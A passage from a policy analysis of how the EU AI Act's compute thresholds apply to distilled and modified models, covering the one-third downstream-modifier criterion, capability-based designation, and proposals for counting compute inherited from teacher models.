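If the teacher's provider also made the student, its duties for the teacher may cover both models. The teacher's total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP makes it a presumed systemic-risk model, so the provider must assess and reduce its risks throughout its lifecycle. Those duties extend to the student if it is part of that lifecycle, in which case the student's own total hardly matters. If the student is a separate model, its total of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP is too low for the presumption to apply.

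Under paragraph 22 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider then develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. The law firm Orrick, in its summary *EU Commission* (2025), says that later development by the original provider never creates a new model and that the one-third criterion applies only when someone else modifies the model.

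Paragraph 22 offers some support for including the student. In it, the Commission says it understands "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation, merging and quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

But the hypothetical student has its own weights and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, four fifths of which the teacher did not write. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. The student had such a run, so it seems to begin its own lifecycle. The better reading is probably that this student is a separate model, while a student that starts from the teacher's weights is not. The text does not settle the matter, however, and the Commission could still use its reference to distillation to argue the opposite.

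The annex also leaves this unclear. It excludes the training of a distillation teacher "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The Commission evidently expected the teacher and student to be the same model in some cases, but it does not explain which.

A student model is also hard to describe as a later development of its teacher's pre-training when that pre-training is still under way. Epoch AI point out, for example, that Meta "codistilled" Llama 4 Maverick from the larger Behemoth, meaning that Meta trained the two together.

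The lifecycle concept works better against the route described earlier, in which a company trains a model with reinforcement learning and then distils it back into the base model it came from. Both copies come from the same pre-training run, so they are stages of one model. That model passed 10^25 FLOP when the company trained the first copy, and making a second copy with less compute should not bring it back below that figure.

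### Capability below the threshold

A model can fall under the systemic-risk rules even if its compute total is below 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 of the AI Act covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. A student model that matched the most advanced models would meet the test however little compute its provider counted, and the provider's duties would begin as soon as it did.

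Nothing would alert the Commission automatically. Providers have to notify it when their model meets a requirement that creates the presumption. Unless the Commission adopts further criteria, the only such requirements are the 10^25 threshold and a separate compute test for modified systemic-risk models. Under the Act, benchmarks and other technical tools should also play a part in judging capabilities, but it is up to the Commission to specify them.

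The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. Paragraph 43 describes two routes:

- The Commission can conclude that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. The duties begin when it informs the provider.
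- It can designate a model with high-impact capabilities whose provider should have notified it and did not. The duties then date back to when the model first met the test, and the provider may face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider that the Commission designates by the equivalence route can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons. When a provider contests a classification, safeguards it has added do not count as evidence that the model lacks systemic risk, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that remains.

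In response to critics who say that compute misses capable small models, Erben and colleagues argue that the Commission can designate models based on capability, so it does not need to lower the threshold each time algorithms improve. They recommended raising it instead, to 10^26, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Designation would then matter more, because a larger number of capable models would fall below the threshold.

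They also suggest that regulators compare benchmark scores with reported compute and investigate models that perform unusually well for their total. This check was meant to catch providers who under-report compute, but it would also flag a strong distilled student. To tell the two apart, the Commission would still have to ask how the provider trained the model.

The capability test can also miss distilled models, because the Commission does not tie "high-impact" to a fixed level and expects the standard to rise as the most advanced models improve. Distilled models usually trail the frontier by some months, so a student could reach a level that would have met the test a year earlier but fall short of the current standard, while its compute also stays below 10^25. For a model like Kimi K2.5, which trailed GPT-5 by about six months, the Commission may have a stronger case for designation based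 on impact, particularly if many people use the model. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but a company that releases open weights may not know how many businesses use them.

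## When a modifier becomes a provider under the EU's one-third criterion

The European Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle covers only the original provider's own work. The AI Act does not specify when another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself, so the Commission set out a test based largely on compute in its 2025 guidelines.

### The test

The Commission calls such companies downstream modifiers. They are actors other than the original provider that alter a general-purpose model and do not act on the provider's behalf. The test has three parts:

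1. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.
2. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification took more than one third of the original model's training compute.
3. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed amount applies. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24, for a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22, for any other.

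The one-third criterion is only indicative, so a smaller modification might in principle also make someone a provider. The Commission spells out such an exception for its 10^23 FLOP criterion but not for this one, and its FAQ presents one third as if it were the whole test. A company below one third can reasonably expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider, though a court could read the Act differently.

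### Why the line is relative

The Commission starts from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, which says that important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product. The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model enough that authorities and companies building on it need to know. The modifier has probably also used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. If the original was a systemic-risk model, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. The Commission cites no experiment to support a threshold of a third rather than a fifth or a half.

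The line is relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. Suppose the original developer trained a model with N parameters on D tokens, and a modifier trains it on another d tokens. By the 6ND formula, the modifier's share is:

(6 × N × d) / (6 × N × D) = d / D

Because the number of parameters cancels out, a modifier doing ordinary further training becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If an 8-billion-parameter model and a 400-billion-parameter model were both trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold for each is 5 trillion tokens. Reaching it takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the larger. The Commission wanted this result so that the rule would not discourage companies from modifying small models.

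This reasoning applies much better to continued pre-training than to reinforcement learning, which can greatly change a model with a small fraction of its original training compute.

### What the modifier has to do

A modifier's duties as a provider cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need cover only the data it used for the change. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the modifier releases the result under a free and open-source licence that meets the Commission's conditions, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

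A modifier that becomes a provider by modifying a systemic-risk model has much heavier duties, because the Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet all the other duties for systemic-risk models, and the open-source exemptions do not apply. It can contest the classification in its notification, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

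A company that modifies a smaller model can also come under the systemic-risk rules, because a model's total training compute includes the compute used to train any weights it reuses. Cursor's Composer 2 seems to be an example. Cursor says it added about three times the compute used to train the base model, Kimi K2.5. That is about nine times the amount that makes a modifier a provider, and it implies a total of roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

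If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it would therefore be the provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk. Cursor could argue that a programming model is too narrow to be general-purpose, but the Commission counts code as text and does not list programming among its examples of narrow tasks.

### Four worked cases

The table applies the criterion to four situations, with the last one shown both ways.

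| Modification | Original model, FLOP | Added, FLOP | Share | Is the modifier a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider repeats R1-Zero's training on DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 3 × 10^22 | About 1% | No |
| Fine-tuning takes a model past 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 31% | No |
| A second company trains a model that another has already modified | 5.2 × 10^24, of which the first modifier added 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 23% | No |
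| A company fine-tunes a large model and knows its training compute | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 10% | No |
| The same, but the company cannot find out the figure | Unknown | 5 × 10^24 | Unknown | Yes |

An outsider could repeat R1-Zero's training about 30 times before reaching the one-third threshold of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Even the older estimate of R1-Zero's compute, about a fifth of V3's, is below that threshold. Yet the training raised V3's score in competition mathematics by 62 points, which is surely a significant change in capability. The indicative criterion therefore gives the wrong result under the Commission's general test.

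Nobody else is clearly responsible for the change either. The Commission's reasoning implies that the provider of a systemic-risk model can foresee smaller modifications and should allow for them in its risk assessment. But V3's training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, so DeepSeek has no duty to do such an assessment unless the model qualifies as systemic-risk in some other way.

**Passing 10^25 in total.** In the second case, the finished model has 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP behind it, but the modifier is not a provider because it added only 31%, and the original provider did not make the modification. Hacker and Holweg report in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that, under an additional test in the Commission's consultation paper, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work took the combined compute past 10^25 for the first time. Hacker and Holweg supported the test because it would stop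 companies from avoiding the rules by splitting development between them.

The final guidelines do not include that rule. It had its own drawback, since a trivial fine-tuning run on a model just below the threshold could have made a small firm responsible for a systemic-risk model.

If all the modifier's compute counts, this gap is narrow. A modifier can add at most a third of the original model's training compute without becoming a provider, so only a model trained with at least 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP can pass 10^25 in this way. Kimi K2.5, trained with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would need 72% more compute to reach 10^25.

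Synthetic data widens the gap, because the Commission's narrower count for models without systemic risk seems to exclude the compute used to generate it. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private training text with a large teacher model, then 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 on that text. Under the narrower count, the company's compute would be only 9% of the original model's, but the modified model's cumulative total would be about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

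**Successive modifiers.** In the third case, two companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original model's compute. Neither becomes a provider, whether the second measures its share against the original model or the version it received. Together they have added 60% of the original compute, and the Commission has no rule for this. If each company in a chain adds just under a third to the compute of the model it receives, three companies can multiply the original compute by 2.4, and five by 4.2. Open-weight models make such chains easy because anyone can publish a derivative for the next company to train further.

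For a base model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for becoming a provider is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP if the modifier knows the original figure, and five times lower if it does not. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore becomes a provider only because it cannot find out how much compute the original training used. It has no clear right to that information. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the documentation that the original provider keeps for the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, covers computational resources. The FAQ does not list them in the documentation for companies that build on the model.

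Below the systemic-risk threshold, the difference can be up to a hundredfold. For Kimi K2.5, the line falls from 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^22. At the H100 price and speed assumed earlier, the cost of reaching it drops from $2.7 million to about $47,000, an amount a small firm might well spend. The lower line is also within the range of estimates for R1-Zero, so an outsider repeating that training might have become a provider if nobody could work out V3's compute.

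Modifiers can often estimate the original model's training compute, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, and many developers publish the number of training tokens. The fallback matters most when the developer keeps its data secret.

### Distilling and fine-tuning through an API

A developer who trains a student model on Claude's answers does not modify Claude, because Claude's weights stay unchanged. The Commission does not address this case directly, but the conclusion follows from the criterion, which compares the compute used for the new training with the compute used to train the model being modified. A student trained from scratch has no such original model. Its developer is an ordinary provider if the student is a general-purpose model and goes on the EU market.

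A developer who trains a student from open weights is modifying the open-weight model, not the teacher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student is a modification of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that took less than 0.1% of the compute used to train Qwen2.5. That ratio does not depend on how much the student learned from its teacher, R1.

If a teacher model was above a compute threshold, Hacker and Holweg would classify its student as having the corresponding capabilities unless there was evidence to the contrary.

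Fine-tuning through an API is harder to classify, because it does change the model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider typically runs the training on its own servers and keeps the resulting weights. The Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and says control over the weights may be an important factor.

If the customer can only send requests to the finished version, the original provider appears to be the modifier. The new version then belongs to the original model's lifecycle, and the provider's existing duties extend to it. This seems sensible because, although the customer chooses the training examples, only the provider can test every version and withdraw a dangerous one. A customer who can download the weights looks much more like a downstream modifier.

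Few customers who modify a large model through an API would use close to a third of the compute used to train it. If the Commission treated these customers as the modifiers, usually no provider would be responsible for the change.

### A 15% line and a fixed line

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the 15% line to decide when fine-tuning counts towards the former US threshold of 10^26, not who becomes a provider. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, from retraining labelled as fine-tuning. They would also add up the compute from successive rounds of fine-tuning, which the Commission does not do.

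They present the figure as a finding about fine-tuning, but they derived it from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study of how loss falls as developers use more compute in pre-training. The standard deviation of the loss there was about 1%, so they took a 2% fall as the smallest improvement they could detect with 95% certainty. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, a 2% fall requires compute to rise by a factor of:

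0.98^(−1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With −0.050, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured, the same calculation gives 50%.

On Pistillo and Villalobos's curve, the EU's one-third criterion corresponds to a 4.2% fall in loss. R1-Zero's 1% corresponds to a 0.15% fall, which would be far too small to detect. The curve describes more training of the same kind, so it cannot predict the effect of a different kind. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an exception, the training method UL2R, which can drastically improve performance on some tasks with 0.1–1% of the pre-training compute.

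California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set fixed thresholds for compute and cost. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A copy with less fine-tuning, or none, was a "covered model derivative".

A fixed compute threshold becomes stricter as models grow, because it is a smaller share of the base model's training compute. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30% of the compute for a base model trained with 10^26 operations, but only 3% for one trained with 10^27. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning apparently did not count if the base model was not already covered.

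| Modification | EU: is the modifier a provider? | 15% line: does the fine-tuning count? | SB 1047: is the result a new covered model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's training, repeated on V3 (1%) | No | No | No |
| 2 × 10^25 added to a base of 9 × 10^25 (22%) | No | Yes, and the total passes 10^26 | No |
| 4 × 10^25 added to a base of 2 × 10^26 (20%) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Composer 2 (about 300%) | Yes | Yes, but the total is below 10^26 | No |

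### Testing the modified model

A regulator could also measure how much the model has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) set out two ways to do this. They ran no experiments, and they set no threshold because they consider that a policy decision.

The method they prefer compares capability profiles. Testers estimate the level of both models in four broad cognitive domains, then add up the absolute differences. If one company raises a model by 0.6 in one domain and a second company then raises it by 0.6 in another, the distance from the first model is 1.2, the sum of the two steps. The straight-line distance would be 0.85.

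Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the simple sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. A regulator could use the sum to show that two small modifications had together produced a very different model, but would still have to decide which company was responsible.

The other method compares the two models' answers to individual test questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

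Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they instead agree on 90%, their similarity score is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

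This method is more sensitive to narrow changes, but the result depends on which questions the testers choose. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because general-purpose models handle many kinds of task. But a profile may barely change when a modification improves a few specific skills. Profiles also do not measure what a model is inclined to do. A company could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests without changing its capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's risk can change this way, and leave a measure that includes such tendencies to future work.

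Full testing takes effort, so they also describe how to look for a cheaper proxy, such as compute, cost, the amount of data or the number of parameters changed:

1. Researchers choose one way of altering models, such as a particular fine-tuning method.
2. They vary its settings systematically and apply it to several models.
3. They compare each model's capability profile before and after.
4. If a proxy predicts the change well enough, the regulator bases a threshold on it.

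The compute proxy may have to differ between methods, because some change a model much more than others for the same compute. The direction of change matters too, because adding a skill is much harder than removing one. Compute is no use as a proxy for quantisation, which can alter a model's behaviour without any training.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a check they call consequence scanning. Before releasing a modified model, a company would assess what could go wrong, and it would become a provider if it found a major new risk, however little compute it had used. They argue that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen industrial data would normally pass the check, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not.

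The check depends on the modifier's own judgement, and a company that wants to avoid a provider's duties has little reason to be thorough. Without testing the model, it is also least likely to find the changes it didn't expect.

### The case for a high line

The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that most companies could fine-tune models without taking on a provider's duties. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024. No regulator could examine that many models closely, and most of them probably pose little risk.

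The threshold would have to be about 1% to include R1-Zero. At the prices used above, that is roughly $47,000 of computing for V3 and about $10,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Many small firms and university groups would then become providers for routine work. At one third, the figures for the same two models are about $1.5 million and $340,000, and a company that can spend that much can probably also afford the paperwork.

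Testing every modification would also be hard on small firms. Hacker and Holweg consider a rule that treats each fine-tuned model as substantially changed until tests show otherwise. They find it consistent with the Act's focus on risk, but reject it because many companies lack the staff and technical skill for such tests. They add that a modifier below the one-third threshold can still be liable for harm under product liability and tort law, and that separate rules apply if it uses the model for a high-risk purpose such as recruitment.

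These arguments are strongest for systemic-risk duties. A small firm that fine-tunes a very large model could hardly carry out the evaluations and security work expected of the original developer. The arguments are weaker for documentation, since a company that has trained a model already knows what data and methods it used. The Commission could set a lower threshold for documentation and keep one third for the other duties. That would give the AI Office a record of training runs like R1-Zero's without demanding much from the companies.

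### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on these models. In November, Uuk reported that the office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

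As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published a revision of the one-third criterion or a decision about a downstream modifier, though it may have raised the issue with companies privately. In 2025 it called the criterion "primarily forward-looking", because few modifications were large enough to meet it, and said its approach might change as the technology developed. Cursor's models suggest that some modifications are now large enough to meet the criterion.

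A company that wrongly decides it is below the one-third threshold could remain at risk of a fine for years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limitation period, with a maximum of ten years.

A company that modifies a general-purpose model purely for internal use should not normally take on a provider's duties, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June paper from a European think tank. The exemption ends if the model is essential to a product or service for others, affects people's rights or has systemic risk. A company could lose it without noticing, for example when a model built for back-office work starts to support a customer service. The paper deals mostly with high-risk systems and does not discuss the one-third figure.

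CERRE asks the AI Office for guidance on this. For high-risk systems, it also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. A similar check for general-purpose models would help when several companies modify a model in turn, provided each company recorded the compute it added and passed that record on.

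## Whether a model should be charged with the compute it inherits

A developer can train a student on the output of a very large teacher and stay below the EU's threshold, because the teacher's own training does not count towards the student's total. The case for closing this gap has four steps:

1. Regulators use training compute as a proxy for capability.
2. Capability passes from one model to another through teachers, synthetic data and reused weights.
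3. Regulators should therefore charge each model with its inherited compute as well as its own.
4. They can measure inherited compute well enough to apply a threshold to it.

There is strong evidence that capability passes between models, although a teacher model's text transfers reasoning and tool use much better than facts. The rest of the argument is less well supported.

### How good a proxy compute still is

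Anthropic published figures on 4 December 2026 that weaken the link between compute and capability. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The figure refers to a single training run, and many models used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Most of these models would therefore be below California's threshold.

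On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's pre-training losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Reinforcement learning can explain such differences because it can raise a model's capability without changing its pre-training loss.

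Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the low compute figures. Distillation could be another reason, and outsiders cannot tell which matters more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. A figure for a single run would leave out the compute used to train a teacher model like that. If Nesov is right, the low figures are a reason to count inherited compute, but if better algorithms explain them, they are a reason to rely less on compute altogether.

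Since June, Anthropic has recommended that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that it could raise costs for smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks called 10^25 about 100 times below the compute of leading models. Four days later, Anthropic's statement showed that this comparison does not hold for most Claude models.

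A lower threshold would not settle how to treat distilled models. The student model in the earlier worked example took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so even a California threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not cover it unless the state also counted some of the compute behind the model's training data.

### Whether adding the teacher's compute improves the proxy

Even if capability passes from teacher to student, a count that includes the teacher's compute could predict the student's capability less well. DeepSeek's students allow a rough test because they all learned from the same 800,000 examples. The table again assumes 18 trillion pre-training tokens for each Qwen model. The full count adds the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, the teacher's base model, and leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which add little.

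| Student | Its own pre-training, FLOP | Full count, FLOP | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 78.1% |

V3 has the lowest full count and the highest score. Its pre-training is counted only once because V3 is the base of both the student and the teacher. The smallest Qwen student has a slightly higher full count than V3 but scored 49 points lower. The students' own compute predicts their scores much better than the full count does.

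However, the students' own compute is a poor guide to their capability when they are compared with models that had no such teacher. The smallest student used about half as much pre-training compute as GPT-3, yet it scored three times as high on AIME as GPT-4o. The teacher's compute clearly contributed something, but a FLOP used to train the teacher added less to the student's capability than a FLOP used to train the student.

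A regulator could allow for this by giving the teacher's compute a weight:

counted compute = the student's count + w × the teacher's training compute

Setting w to 0 gives the EU's present rule, and setting it to 1 counts inherited compute in full. Epoch AI say that researchers still poorly understand how the different sources of compute contribute to capability, let alone how they interact. The evidence also suggests that no single value of w would work. A thousand of R1's examples improved a Qwen model about as much as 800,000 did, and the strongest of five teacher models produced the weakest agent.

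The exact weight matters little for the worked example. The teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the student's EU count with private text is 9.8 × 10^24, so any weight above 0.4% would take it past 10^25. If the text were public, the weight would have to exceed 16%. Even with private text and all of the teacher's compute counted, the total would be 6.0 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold.

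### Counting everything a project uses

Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue for a broad count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, mainly to prevent gaming. They worry that if regulators count only the final training run, developers will shift work to steps the rules leave out, such as building datasets, training teacher models, or training several models and keeping the best. Their proposal would count all of these steps, including discarded work that contributed nothing directly to the final weights.

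Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million left out the training of R1, the model used to train it to reason. The omission may be small here, since DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which would add about 5%. But V3 must have been trained with an earlier version of R1, whose cost is unknown, because DeepSeek made the released version from V3. The incentive they describe would be much stronger if a legal duty depended on the reported figure.

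Casper and colleagues would count only the compute that a developer incurs through its own work, purchases and partnerships. The developer would not have to count the compute behind open models and datasets that it gets free from others. They argue that the history of an open resource is often impossible to trace, and that anyone can already use the resource, so it sets a minimum level of capability that is available without effort.

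This means that the count for the worked student depends on where the teacher came from:

| How the developer obtains the teacher's text | Counted compute, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Trains the teacher and runs it | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Runs an open-weight teacher that another company trained | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Pays another company to run its closed teacher | About 9.8 × 10^24, partly estimated |
| Downloads text that another company has published | 1.8 × 10^24 |

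The third row is an interpretation, because the paper discusses the compute used to answer a customer's queries but does not say whether the customer also inherits the compute used to train the model. If the customer does not, Moonshot would not have to count any of the compute used to train Claude. A company that distils its own flagship model would get the highest count, and one that distils a competitor's would get a sixth of that for an identical student. The rule would then measure a project's size well, but the capability of the resulting model much less well.

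Without a further condition, the exemption for open resources would let a developer publish its own half-finished model, download it again and not count the compute used to train it. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count the compute used for anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. They define a developer to include companies that formally work together, so partners could not avoid the rule by dividing the work.

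A developer could still release a teacher model and wait. At the recent pace of progress, a six-month delay equals about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to the 8 points by which open-weight models trailed in the first part of 2026. A frontier company would lose its lead by waiting, but a developer that is already behind might give up much less.

The paper also recommends separate thresholds for compute and for money, either of which would trigger the rules. Both are needed because machine-written data can take a great deal of compute while costing little, and paying people to write data is expensive but uses no FLOP. A cost threshold would help most when a developer buys text from a closed teacher model, because the developer knows the price even if it cannot find out how much compute was used. At the H100 price and speed assumed earlier, generating the training text for the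 student model in the worked example would cost about $11 million. Developers would justify their estimates and exemptions in an itemised report that auditors could check.

### Many students and untraceable teachers

Full counting counts the same computation more than once. If ten students learn from the teacher in the worked example, regulators would attribute 5 × 10^26 FLOP of teacher training to them, ten times what the teacher's developer used. This repetition is acceptable for a threshold, which exists to find capable models, because a student is no less capable when its teacher has other students. It would be unfair if the count were a tax or a share of a fixed budget.

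Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would create a worse problem, because a company could lower the compute counted for its most capable student by training a few hundred trivial ones. With more than 250 students, each would inherit less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the student in the worked example would fall back below 10^25 FLOP.

The EU's exclusion of teacher training resembles one in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the treaty's reason for its exclusion does not apply to teachers. Article 1 lets a country subtract from its calculated production of a controlled chemical the amount "entirely used as feedstock in the manufacture of other chemicals". This is reasonable because making the new chemical destroys the feedstock. A factory that turns a tonne of HCFC-22 into the raw material for non-stick coatings no longer has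 that tonne to release, and it needs another for the next batch. The resemblance is closest when a company uses the teacher only to make students, but even then the teacher remains intact and can train any number of them, and each student may retain the abilities that concern the regulator.

Repeated distillation is a more serious difficulty. If each student becomes the teacher of the next, a full count grows with every generation, even when the models do not improve. Suppose the first teacher took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and each later model takes 2 × 10^24. The second model has a full count of 1.1 × 10^25, and the tenth has 2.7 × 10^25. Eventually almost every new model would exceed any fixed threshold. Regulators could count only direct teachers, but developers could then avoid counting the large teacher's compute by putting a small model between it and the final student.

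Web data makes ancestry even harder to define, because people publish large amounts of text that models wrote. If such text made up 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, it would amount to 100 billion tokens, over twenty times as many as DeepSeek used to train its students. A model would learn far less from most of this text than from selected reasoning, but under a strict rule, the developer would still inherit the compute of every model that wrote some of it.

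The rules could count only teachers that a developer uses deliberately. This works when the developer runs the teacher or pays for access, because there are logs and invoices. It works less well with public datasets, because a developer who downloads a large part of the web may collect by accident the same million R1 reasoning traces that another developer downloads deliberately. If the rules exempt all public text, companies can avoid the count by publishing their data, as the EU annex already allows.

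Closed teachers present the opposite problem, because the developer knows which model it used but not how much compute went into it. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate, but Anthropic's statement suggests how unreliable such estimates can be. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks that at least some of them took less than 10^26. If the estimate for the teacher in the worked example were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the student's full count could be anywhere from 2.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes California's threshold.

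Regulators could avoid this uncertainty by telling developers only whether a teacher is above the threshold. Article 52 of the AI Act already requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. A student's developer could check that list without learning how much compute the teacher used, as long as the teacher's provider had notified the Commission.

Inherited compute is easy to measure when the same company made both models, and often possible to estimate when a developer reuses open weights. Requiring an exact total is unrealistic when the compute is inherited through closed teacher models or public text.

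### Other ways to cover the same student

Several alternatives would cover the worked student without adding up everything behind it. The table applies them with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Approach | What decides the result | Is the student covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Present EU count | 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP | No, narrowly |
| Full count | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| Largest single ancestor | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
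| Teacher's status | The teacher is above 10^25 | Yes |
| Threshold ten times lower for reused models | 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP against 10^24 | Yes |
| Duties on companies | The company's own models or total compute | Yes if it trained the teacher, otherwise perhaps not |
| Capability tests | What the student can do | Depends on the results |

Most of the alternatives would treat this student model the same way, so it is better to choose between them by comparing which other models they would cover.

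**The largest ancestor.** Erben and colleagues proposed counting only the largest component when a developer combines existing models. A regulator could extend this to teachers by counting either a student's own compute or that of its largest ancestor, whichever is higher. The total would no longer grow with each generation, and ten similar teachers would count for no more than one. But a developer could combine ten specialists of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each and stay below the threshold, even if the resulting model had all their skills.

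The rule would also treat light and heavy use of a teacher model the same way. The s1 model trained on only 1,000 of Gemini's answers but would inherit all of Gemini's training compute. Those examples improved s1 considerably, but a different 1,000 might do almost nothing.

**The teacher's status or a lower threshold.** Pistillo and Villalobos offer regulators two options. One is to cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold. The rule would count unreleased teachers too, because otherwise a company could train a large model in secret and sell only the student. This works only if regulators can find out about models that companies keep for internal use.

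Their other option is to lower the threshold for reused models in proportion to the compute that reuse saves, up to about tenfold. A tenfold cut would bring the EU's threshold from 10^25 down to 10^24 FLOP. This rule would be much easier to apply to models distilled from a closed teacher, because nobody would need to know the teacher's compute.

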